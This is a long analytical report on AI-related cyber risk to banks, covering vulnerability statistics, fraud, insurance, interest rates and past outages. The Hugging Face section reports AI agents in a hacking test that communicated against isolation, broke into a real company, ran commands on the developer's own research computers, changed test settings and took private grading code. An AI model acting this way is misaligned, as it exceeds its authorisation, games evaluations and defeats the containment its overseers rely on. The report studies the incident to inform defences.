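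Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they described restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

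Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies. The call for a faster change suggests that the weaknesses affect the older methods that the new systems would replace, but this is an inference. Even a serious weakness might take so much computing power to exploit that only a state could do it, or might affect only badly generated keys.

Replacing encryption before an attack arrives prevents forgery but can still leave recorded messages exposed. Suppose a bank needs four years to replace its encryption, a usable attack arrives in six, and customers' records must stay private for five years after they are sent. Nobody can forge the bank's messages, but an eavesdropper who recorded its traffic can read records sent between the end of year one and the end of year four while they are still sensitive. If the attack arrives in three years instead, forgery is also possible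 for a year. If whoever discovers an attack keeps it secret, banks have time to prepare until somebody else discovers it.

The PHP case is a reason for caution here because three teams with good AI tools reported the same problem in 13 days. A mathematical result may be harder to reproduce than a software flaw, but a company cannot prevent a rival's model from finding it. Restricting access also makes it harder for independent cryptographers to check whether the danger is as limited as the companies believe.

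The finders in this case took their findings to the authorities, which counts somewhat against the premise that attackers will have a working version before banks can respond. Nobody has reported a theft or outage resulting from any of the findings. Even a working break would not by itself show harm at the fifth level, because the banks' other checks would remain.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

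In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although no person had told them to. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of hacking ability. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

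METR thought the agents were trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that on July 19 five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

The numbers are the most informative part for banks. If a company tested its agents one at a time and found that 1% would join an attack like this (an invented figure), it would expect about 12 of 1,200 agents to join, assuming they acted independently. But when agents can influence one another, tests of single agents are a poor guide to how the group will behave. Nagaraj and Lee reached this result in theory, and the July break-in is a real example of agents spreading harmful behaviour among themselves.

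The change to the test's settings also resembles the Indian thefts in which attackers altered approval records. An agent that handles payments and can edit its own approval limits could get around a check the same way. A bank can prevent this by keeping the limits on a system the agent cannot reach, if the separation works better than OpenAI's did.

This incident partly supports Karnofsky's argument about hostile AI systems. It shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate against a real organisation and get past barriers meant to contain them. It does not show that they had lasting aims opposed to people's, because trying to do well on a test explains much of what METR found. It also took place during a hacking exercise, where the agents had the skills and tools for an attack. An agent that pays household bills would normally start without those skills and tools.

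Defenders had acted in time with PHP, but here the agents broke into a real company before anyone stopped them. Because OpenAI had run the agents, METR could study their behaviour and reasoning, and it published its findings the following month. Investigators of the Korean attacks had no such access and were still looking for the culprit weeks later. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California alleges that it was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

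### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

Mills reported that unvetted AI agents had entered US customers' bank accounts using passwords the customers had supplied.

A bank that receives the right password cannot easily tell whether Ana, her agent or a thief is using it. If the bank blocks everything that behaves like a program, it locks out customers who want an agent's help, but if it allows such behaviour, its fraud filters can no longer treat it as a sign of fraud. The agent's supplier also becomes a target, since an intruder there might collect the passwords of thousands of customers at many banks.

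A separate key for each agent would remove much of this risk. Ana could let an agent see her balance but not move money, or let it pay existing bills up to £200 a month. The bank could tell when an agent was acting and cancel its access without locking Ana out. The agent might still make mistakes, but no single mistake could cost Ana more than the limit she set.

The reports do not give the number of agents or the sums they controlled, which matter more than whether agents were present. An invented bank with 5 million customers holding £4,000 each would have £20 billion in deposits. If 2% of those customers used agents, and every agent moved its customer's whole balance on the same day, the bank would lose £400 million, or 2% of its deposits. That is less than the 3% fall in demand deposits at the five largest Korean banks in October. To cause a 10% outflow by themselves, agents would have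 to control at least a tenth of the bank's deposits and nearly all act together. If wealthy customers and companies adopt agents first, agents could control that share while most customers still bank for themselves.

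## Statistics on software flaws, breaches and fraud, and what markets expect

Finding out whether attacks are becoming more common requires statistics, because single incidents show only what attackers can do. Most available figures, such as the number of flaws researchers report or the price of insurance, are indirect measures of harm and can change for reasons that have little to do with danger to banks.

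### Reported flaws up to November 2026

Aldasoro and colleagues counted almost 20 new critical CVEs a day between April 1 and mid-May 2026, about twice the rate of 2022–25. The rate has since more than doubled, to about 51 a day from September to November, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The daily averages below come from the dataset's monthly counts.

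| Period | Critical CVEs per day | All CVEs per day | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.9 | 131 | 8.3% |
| January–March 2026 | 16.2 | 162 | 10.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 23.7 | 223 | 10.6% |
| July–August 2026 | 50.4 | 355 | 14.2% |
| September–November 2026 | 50.6 | 540 | 9.4% |

By the end of November the year's total had reached 11,346 critical flaws, an average of 31 a day over the full year even if December adds none. The first and weakest of the nine early signs was an average above 20 a day, so on these figures it has appeared. However, that threshold referred to the US National Vulnerability Database, while Epoch AI mostly uses severity scores from the organisations that report the flaws. Poleg points out in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* that the number of records the US database rates each month does not depend on how many arrive, so a series built on its ratings looks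 flatter than one built on the software makers' own reports.

The rise was larger than forecasters expected. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reported in February that FIRST, an association of security teams, expected about 59,000 CVEs in 2026, with a 90% chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673. Epoch AI had counted more than 109,000 by December 5. At November's pace, the total will pass the top of that range before the end of the year.

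AI explains only part of the increase in CVEs. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compared the count for the first four months with a lower figure from FIRST and attributed the excess almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly expanded their reporting. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that reporting organisations were clearing backlogs and that many open source projects were getting sustained attention for the first time. Changes in how flaws are recorded can also be mistaken for changes in risk. In 2024, for example, the Linux project began assigning its own CVEs, and thousands of routine bug fixes entered the catalogue.

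Figures for single products avoid some of these problems. Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 in that month's release, under the heading "The AI Apocalypse is Here". Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports 975 in the September release and 1,415 in October's, using counts by Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco.

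The Firefox browser had a similar jump earlier in the year. Aldasoro and colleagues reported a sixfold rise in security fixes after Anthropic announced Mythos. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) puts the underlying numbers at 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, about seventeen times the 2025 rate. Mythos found 271 of the 423 flaws, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's staff found the rest with Mythos, other models and older methods. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

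### Whether more reported flaws mean more danger

Suppose a program has 500 hidden flaws. If its makers find and fix 400 of them in a month, the number of reported flaws rises sharply, but an attacker searching the updated program has only 100 left to find. The same 400 reports mean more danger if many customers don't install the update, because attackers can study it to learn what the flaws were. The reports may have little bearing on danger if the flaws were in code that no outsider can reach and hadn't been reported before because nobody had looked.

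The danger therefore depends heavily on how quickly organisations install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already using. Suppose a bank uses software affected by 1% of critical flaws and takes 87 days to patch each one. At the 2025 rate, it would have about nine unpatched critical flaws at any time (0.109 a day × 87 days). At the autumn 2026 rate, it would have about 44, and would have to patch each flaw within 19 days to get back to nine. A surge in reports from defenders can therefore increase the danger for a while at a bank that patches slowly.

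One unpatched flaw is often not enough for an attacker. Firefox runs code from websites behind a barrier, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser. According to Mozilla's records, the AI models repeatedly tried one way through the barrier and failed, because engineers had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of repairing its flaws one by one. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Mythos findings "high", but it bases that rating on the type of crash and doesn't normally check whether an attack would work.

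Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off. Its researchers argue that the models are working through decades of old code and finding known types of flaw. They compare this with "format string" flaws, which programmers first recognised as a class in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. Mozilla's plan to scan each new change to Firefox with AI would also leave fewer new flaws to find.

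Epoch AI's figures give this view some early support. Critical flaws peaked at about 59 a day in August and fell to 48 in November, while the total for all flaws kept rising. This pattern would make sense if searchers had found many of the worst flaws first and were moving on to lesser ones. But almost 1,500 of November's flaws had no severity score yet, so part of the fall may disappear once they are scored, and better models could start another rise. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws.

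### How many flaws attackers use

Researchers have seen attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws. Attackers were already using one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release, three of the 975 in September and two of the 622 in July. Cisco Talos found that published CVEs rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of known exploited flaws rose 37%.

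Growth in exploited flaws may be catching up with growth in published flaws. In mid-2026, Cisco Talos had measured growth of only 13%. By November 27, the US list of exploited flaws had gained 324 entries in 2026, 45% more than the 2025 figure of 224 in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Officials add a flaw only when they have evidence of an attack, so some flaws from the autumn will join the list later. The 45% growth is worrying, but still far below the growth in published flaws.

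VulnCheck's wider list shows much the same for the first half of 2026. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months, while all CVEs grew by 45%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which is the usual level and half of what would count as an early sign. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. But these figures end in June, before the steepest rise in reports and before OpenAI released either Astra model. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a Google Threat Intelligence Group study from the end of September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

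Lists of exploited flaws also don't measure how widely each flaw is used. A flaw that criminals use against 10,000 firms counts the same as one they use against a single firm. An attacker with one reliable exploit has little need for a second, so attacks could multiply while the list barely grows. The lists are incomplete too. Cisco Talos notes that the US list is conservative and mainly reflects what federal agencies can see. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 flaws against its decoy computers, and only 12 of those were on the US list.

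Estimates of how fast attackers move differ even more. The security firm Rapid7 found that attackers took three days on average to exploit serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Another Rapid7 figure appears in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Garrity's median was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Mandiant found that exploitation in 2025 began, on average, about a week before the patch. These firms studied different flaws and measured from different starting points, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend.

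Even within one series, the typical age of exploited flaws can fall without attackers becoming any faster. If a surge in reports meant that most recent flaws were only weeks old, attackers choosing at random among recent flaws would typically exploit younger ones. Garrity's data give some reason to suspect this happened, because the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

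If attackers take three days to start exploiting a flaw and organisations take 87 to patch it, a typical exploited flaw is open to attack for 84 days. Attackers who cut their time to one day would add two days to that period, while organisations that patched within 30 days would remove 57. This comparison of two firms' figures is only rough, but it suggests that slow patching by many organisations matters more than AI's effect on the speed of attack.

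Rapid7 found AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. The true share may be higher, since an attacker's tools often leave no trace. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) found that known AI-assisted campaigns had relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, as the attackers in India did. They also thought AI might already be finding ordinary flaws faster than organisations could fix them.

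### Breaches and losses

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the best-known yearly count of breaches. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years (*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026). Breaches involving an outside supplier rose 60% and made up 48% of the total.

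Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data run from November 2024 to October 2025. They end before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they are mainly useful as a baseline for later years. Verizon said in its announcement that AI had cut the time attackers need from months to hours. But its researchers attributed the rising share of breaches caused by software flaws more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). That share would also rise if firms replaced passwords with passkeys and so had fewer breaches from stolen passwords, even if attackers exploited no more software flaws than before.

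Counts of breaches are a poor measure of the money lost. The known losses from the autumn 2026 attacks are far below the $2.5 billion that the IMF estimated in 2024 for an extreme loss at a single firm. Even a hundred Indian thefts of $2 million each would total less than a tenth of that. These sums leave out the cost of repairs and lost business, which victims often discover months later.

### Sam Altman's warning of a fraud crisis

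On July 22, 2025, Altman told bankers and officials at a Federal Reserve conference that criminals would use AI to get into customers' accounts. Axios' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts* (2025) reported that Altman expected this "very, very soon". His main example was the voiceprint, a recording that some banks match against a caller's voice. Banker & Tradesman (2025) quoted him as saying that AI had "fully defeated" this check.

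By December 2026, more than 16 months had passed since Altman's warning, long enough to expect some sign of a crisis that was due very soon. Altman did not specify a level of losses, so anyone testing the warning has to choose one. The natural sources are the FBI's annual report on internet crime and the figures of UK Finance, the British banks' trade body. The FBI adds up complaints from victims, so its total depends partly on how many people complain. UK Finance collects losses from its members, so its figures also include cases that victims never reported to the police.

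A fair comparison has to be between 2024 and 2026, because Altman gave his warning in the middle of 2025. Full-year totals for 2026 cannot appear until 2027. Fraud was also growing before the warning. If losses were already rising by 30% a year, they would be 69% higher in 2026 than in 2024 without any new crisis (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69), so only an increase clearly above the existing trend would support Altman.

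Fraud losses should also be compared with the total amount of money people move. Suppose losses rise from £1 billion to £1.2 billion while payments rise from £10 trillion to £12 trillion. Losses would be up 20%, but criminals would still be taking 1p of every £100. A doubling of the loss per £100 within two years would be much better evidence of a crisis.

The part of fraud due to AI is harder to isolate, because victims seldom know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. Counts of AI-related complaints miss people who never realised AI was used, include some who blame AI for an ordinary scam, and tend to grow once the authorities start asking about AI. Verizon found that fake text messages and phone calls succeeded 40% more often than fraudulent emails, but criminals can make such calls without AI.

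So the forecast has not yet had a proper test. Altman's point about voiceprints is easier to settle, since a bank can play a cloned voice to its own system and see whether the system accepts it. The AI-assisted thefts from Indian lenders are not evidence for the forecast, because the attackers officials described got in through the lenders' software and servers, not with cloned voices.

### Insurance prices and shares

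Insurers have money at stake, and so far they have not priced in a surge of attacks. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reported in mid-September that US cyber insurance was still getting cheaper, and *Cyber insurance growth challenged as rates fall and AI evolves* (Hughes, 2026) also described falling prices later that month. A rise of 25% for two quarters running would have been an early sign of serious trouble.

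Part of the fall is unrelated to hacking. Commercial insurance of all kinds became 5% cheaper in the third quarter, the ninth quarterly fall in a row, according to Hemenway. Snape also noted that loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, were rising in the US cyber market. More attacks could explain the rise, but so could cheaper premiums alone. An insurer that pays $50 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 50%. If prices fall by 10% and claims stay the same, the ratio rises to 56%.

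Low insurance prices are better evidence about ordinary attacks than about a banking collapse. Most policies last a year, so an insurer that fears trouble in 2029 can wait until then to charge for it. Many policies also cap payouts and exclude war or the failure of public infrastructure, which leaves out much of the harm at the fifth level. The surge in new flaws may affect the terms of insurance before it affects the price. Hinton points out that insurers often ask applicants how fast they patch critical flaws, and Microsoft's October release alone contained 85.

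Share prices reacted faster but are harder to interpret. Aldasoro and colleagues studied the share prices of cybersecurity firms in the days around the Mythos announcement. They estimated how each share normally moved with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large US companies, and measured how far it departed from that pattern. For example, if a share normally moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the index, and it falls 7% on a day when the index falls 1%, the abnormal fall is 5.8 percentage points.

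Security companies' shares had large abnormal falls after the announcement. If investors had mainly expected more attacks, they might have bought these shares, since firms that fear attacks spend more on protection. The usual explanation was that investors thought AI would make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more benign possibility, that firms would use the new models to defend themselves. Neither explanation is much help in judging whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage, and the study covers only about a week of trading after the announcement.

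Bank share prices are unlikely to reveal a small risk of disaster. If investors came to think that a bank's shareholders had a 2% chance of losing everything in the next year, the price should fall by about 2%. Interest rates or a rumour about loans can easily move bank shares that much in a day. A collapse that investors thought likely would show up clearly in the price, but a 2% risk could go unnoticed, even though it would alarm any regulator.

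### Interest rates and the arrival of AGI

The strong claim requires AGI to arrive soon, and interest rates may show whether investors expect that. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that either speeds up economic growth enormously or, if its aims conflict with people's, kills everyone. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save today. Fewer of them want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise well before the AI arrives.

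A standard formula in economics expresses this roughly as

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the risk of extinction is negligible, the real rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 30%, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%.

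Interest rates would rise even if investors were unsure that rapid growth was coming. With the same values and no risk of extinction, a 10% chance of 30% growth in the coming year would raise the one-year rate from 3% to a little over 5%, and a 50% chance would raise it to about 15%. US government bonds yield far less than 15% above inflation. Either investors are far less confident than the AI Futures Project, or they don't expect very capable AI to produce such growth soon after it arrives.

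In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), markets in January 2025 implied that AGI was still some way off. Investors have since seen nearly two years of rapid AI progress, so these readings are weak evidence of what they expect at the end of 2026.

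The second explanation is hard to rule out. An investor who thinks rates are too low can bet on a rise by selling long-term bonds, but the bet may lose money for years before it pays off. Few investors can wait that long, so markets might correct the mistake slowly.

Marginal Revolution also published a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, extra money would matter less to them later. But if it also created things that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds decades to life, people might save more to afford them, which would hold interest rates down. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI also have a reason to save more. People who fear extinction may not borrow heavily, because they would still owe the money if they were wrong.

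A rise in rates would not prove the argument right either, because government deficits and company borrowing to build data centres also push rates up. The two parts of the strong claim also imply opposite movements in rates. The approach of AGI should raise real rates, but in a banking panic investors often rush into government bonds, which lowers the rates on them.

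## How banks have come through outages and earlier attacks

Banks have dealt with hackers and computer failures for decades, so past incidents are a more direct test of their resilience than share prices or interest rates. As of 2024, the IMF had found no cyberattack that became systemic. Five large incidents from the past decade show how much damage the financial system has absorbed and how much of the recovery depended on luck. None is known to have relied on AI.

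| Incident | Size | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank theft, February 2016 | $101 million taken, of $951 million attempted | One long weekend | About a third of the money returned |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion of damage worldwide | Days to weeks | Firms rebuilt their computers from backups |
| ICBC's US broker, November 2023 | $9 billion temporarily owed to one bank | Days for urgent trades, longer for full service | The parent company supplied money |
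| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 97% repaired in about six days | Staff repaired many machines by hand |
| Bybit theft, February 2025 | About $1.5 billion | About three days to replace the reserves | Other crypto firms lent money, but most of the loot was lost |

### The thefts from Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

In February 2016, thieves who had hacked into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 forged payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps some of its dollars. The New York Fed carried out five and held back the other 30, partly by luck. Several instructions named a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and the word "Jupiter" triggered a closer look because it was also in the name of a shipping company under US sanctions.

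Another bank questioned a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka because the thieves had misspelled "foundation", and that money came back. Most of the $81 million that reached the Philippines disappeared through casinos. The thieves timed the attack so that weekends in Dhaka and New York and a public holiday in Manila delayed the response. Even so, the loss was well under 1% of Bangladesh's foreign reserves, and no other bank failed because of it.

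The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was about 15 times as large. The attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, tampered with software from an outside supplier. Bybit's staff saw what looked like a routine transfer and approved it. Customers then withdrew about $4 billion in two days, roughly a quarter of what the exchange had held. Bybit had no central bank or deposit insurance behind it, but it kept paying withdrawals, borrowed from other crypto firms, and replaced the missing reserves within about three days.

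Both thefts reached the third level of harm. Bybit's case is more useful for understanding panic, because a large theft set off a run and the firm survived.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike failure

In June 2017, attackers hid malicious software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments blamed Russian military hackers. NotPetya spread between computers without human direction and made their data unreadable. It hit more than 20 Ukrainian banks, along with ministries, power companies and shops' card terminals. By one widely cited account, it brought down a large bank's network in 45 seconds.

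Of the five incidents, NotPetya came closest to the fifth level of harm. Systems at many institutions failed at once, and Ukraine's economy suffered. Banco de España defines a systemic episode as simultaneous, severe and prolonged. NotPetya met the first two conditions but not the third, because Ukraine's banks were working again before it could become a banking crisis. None of the five incidents was systemic by that definition, though a looser one would include NotPetya.

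At the Danish shipping company Maersk, NotPetya wiped all but one copy of the records of who was allowed to use what on the company's network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers an update with an accidental fault that made Windows computers crash and kept them from restarting. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some banks' customers could not log in, but the main settlement systems between banks kept running. Recovery was fairly quick because every machine had the same fault, deleting one file fixed it, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs.

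### Cash shortages at ICBC's broker and Silicon Valley Bank

The US broker of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) settles trades in US government bonds for other firms. In November 2023, a ransomware attack cut it off from the market, and staff sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Because the broker could not complete trades normally, it temporarily owed the bank BNY Mellon $9 billion, many times its own capital, and ICBC had to send it money. The New York Fed's economists simulated this kind of shortage. It stopped at one firm because ICBC covered it, but a broker without a rich parent might have failed.

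None of these incidents caused anything like the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, which involved no attack. The bank served technology companies and had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On March 8 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of the bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. Regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history, lost about $17 billion in deposits over ten days in 2008.

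A true bank run can be very fast. Silicon Valley Bank lost roughly the same share of its deposits in one day as the mildest run in Duffie and Younger's study took in 30 days. Korean deposits fell much less, and much more slowly, in October 2026.

The size of the initial loss was a poor predictor of whether an institution survived. Bybit lost about 9% of its assets and survived. Silicon Valley Bank failed after announcing a loss of less than 1% of its assets. Its depositors knew that its remaining bonds had also fallen in value, by nearly as much as the bank's entire capital, and that more than nine-tenths of deposits were uninsured. An attack on a sound bank gives customers less reason to withdraw their money, unless it destroys the records needed to show that the bank is sound.

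### Shared systems that failed in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary faults have also interrupted service at several banks at once. King's *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks* (2026) reported that a failure at Google Cloud on October 20, 2026 affected customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut. ntv's *Cloud-Störung bei Google legt Banken lahm* (2026) located the fault at a data centre in London and reported that bank customers elsewhere in Europe also had problems. An attacker who disabled the same data centre could presumably have disrupted the same banks without breaking into any of them.

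Central banks' own systems fail too. T2, the European Central Bank's system for settling payments between banks, went down on June 29, 2026 and again a week later. PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026) reports that a software update caused both, and that the ECB resolved the second in under an hour. In 2025, a hardware failure stopped T2 for seven hours and delayed salaries and welfare payments for thousands of people. Banks sent the delayed payments once the system returned. That outage was much shorter than the several days it takes for the New York Fed's simulated shortages to become enormous.

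### The US bank outages of November 2026

On Monday, November 16, 2026, customers of several of the largest US banks had trouble reaching their accounts. CBS News' *Major U.S. banks report widespread service outages* named Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase among them. Xinhua's *Service outages reported at major U.S. banks* (2026) added U.S. Bank and described rising complaints at Truist, Wells Fargo and the payment app Zelle. By 2 p.m. in New York, the tracking site Downdetector had received nearly 4,800 reports about Chase. Those reports came from people who chose to complain to one website, so they are a poor measure of how many of Chase's tens of millions of customers had a problem.

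Chase blamed a technical bug, "not a cyber issue", and said that some transactions were slow but customers could still access their money. The outages came at the end of a week in which Microsoft's email service had failed worldwide and US flights had stopped for hours, and many people suspected an attack. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, quoted the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, as saying he was 98 percent certain that it was not one.

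The emerging explanation for the outages was that banks were repairing their software too fast. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly implemented patches. AI models had found so many flaws that staff could not test every repair before installing it. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos exposed. A week later its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed the outages to rapid security patching and told customers that their money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

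A small risk per patch adds up quickly. If each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs 100 a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. If it installs 1,415, one for each flaw in Microsoft's October release, the chance is about 76%. Software makers bundle many fixes into one update, so the real number of risky changes is smaller, but installing more updates still raises the chance of an outage.

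The patching explanation is plausible, but it is less well established than it seems from how many people repeat it. Bank executives gave it to Congress, and politicians who repeat it may be relying largely on what the banks told them. It also makes banks look good, because it presents an outage as a side effect of diligence. None of the banks has identified the patch or the system that failed in its public statements.

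If the explanation is right, AI contributed to the outages by causing defenders to rush. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects the surge of patches to peak and then decline, and compared the patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack. Until the peak passes, banks that hurry to fix flaws risk more outages like these. The November disruption was well short of three days without service at a major bank, the threshold for an early sign of serious trouble.

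### Outages blamed on AI attacks

Headlines about the US outages often went beyond the facts. The day before Forlini's article appeared, Fortune published one with a headline about bank accounts "under attack from rogue AI". Tangermann's headline presented AI as the cause of the outages, and only the text explained that the systems had failed during updates meant to keep out AI-assisted hackers. Hill's (2026) headline, *Bank Glitches And A Massive Cyberattack*, paired the bank failures with a separate attack on 178 websites.

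Germany had similar problems two weeks later, on November 30, when customers of ING, Postbank and the Sparkasse savings banks could not log in, saw blank balances, or found that wages and pensions had not arrived. That day *German banks hit by widespread outages* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, added to its headline that AI-powered attacks were "still happening and spreading". *Online-Banking bei mehreren Banken nur eingeschränkt verfügbar* (2026), a report by the national broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, described technical problems, and ING confirmed a fault. *Fehlende Gehälter und Renten* (Eberle and Laitinen, 2026) later reported that the problems were over. A software update at the ECB may have caused them, as with T2 in the summer, but this is unconfirmed.

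An attack and a bad update look the same to customers and on complaint trackers. Banks also have a motive to deny an attack, so a denial on the first day is weak evidence. Better evidence comes later, such as a ransom demand, stolen data for sale, a police investigation or a supervisor's report. Korean officials had several of these within two weeks of the first bank's disclosure. Counting every unexplained outage as an AI attack would mean treating faulty updates as evidence for the strong claim.

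### What each safeguard can and cannot stop

Several separate protections limited the damage in these cases, and each has gaps.

Banks can stop or reverse some payments. In the third quarter of 2025, the internal checks of one of the largest payment providers failed, and it passed more than €10 billion of unchecked direct debits to German banks, according to KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026). The banks briefly stopped all of the provider's payments, so honest shops had to wait for their money too. Customers in the euro area can also reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. Instant payments, large transfers between banks and cryptocurrency payments are final within seconds or minutes, so reversal is of little use for them. A bank can ask for such money back, but the Bangladesh thieves had already moved the stolen money into casinos.

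Transaction limits force a thief to split a large theft into many payments. Stealing £20 million in payments of at most £50,000 takes at least 400 of them. If each has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. But limits fail if the thief can change them, as the attackers in India changed approval records. They also do little against fraud spread over many customers, such as taking £1,000 from each of 20,000 accounts to reach the same £20 million.

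Separate copies of account records let a bank restore ledgers that have been destroyed or altered, but they can't undo a theft of data. Many US banks take part in Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme in which each bank stores a nightly copy of its customers' balances in a standard format, cut off from its own network, so that another firm could restore the accounts. Maersk's server in Ghana was an accidental backup of this kind. A nightly copy still misses the current day's payments. If intruders quietly alter records for two weeks, the recent copies will contain the false entries, and a bank that handles 5 million payments a day would have 70 million to recheck.

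Central bank lending can cover a shortage of cash, but only if the borrower has acceptable assets ready to pledge. Silicon Valley Bank did not test its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in 2022, and on its last day it could not pledge enough bonds in time. A loan also cannot restart a crashed computer or replace stolen money, and a central bank may be unable to deliver the loan if its own settlement system is down.

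Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to join a run. Walsh, in *Why banks are so worried the latest AI models will rob them*, cites Australia's cover of A$250,000 per customer as one reason people need not keep their cash at home. The US limit is $250,000, but after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government protected all of its depositors, including those above the limit, to stop the panic spreading. The insurance pays when a bank fails, so it does not help a customer locked out of a working bank for a week. Insurers also need accurate records to know whom to pay. Deposit insurance would work worst in the case the strong claim describes, where many banks fail with corrupted ledgers.

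Refund rules determine who bears the loss from fraud. Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, notes that Australian banks have to investigate fraudulent transactions and refund customers who were not at fault. Cases are harder when a scammer persuades the customer to make the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. US rules mainly cover payments that the customer did not authorise. Refunds give banks a strong reason to stop fraud, but they move the loss to the banks without recovering the money. If fraud grew tenfold, the banks' losses would too, and they would probably pass some of the burden on to customers through fees and slower payments.

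### Official stress tests and exercises

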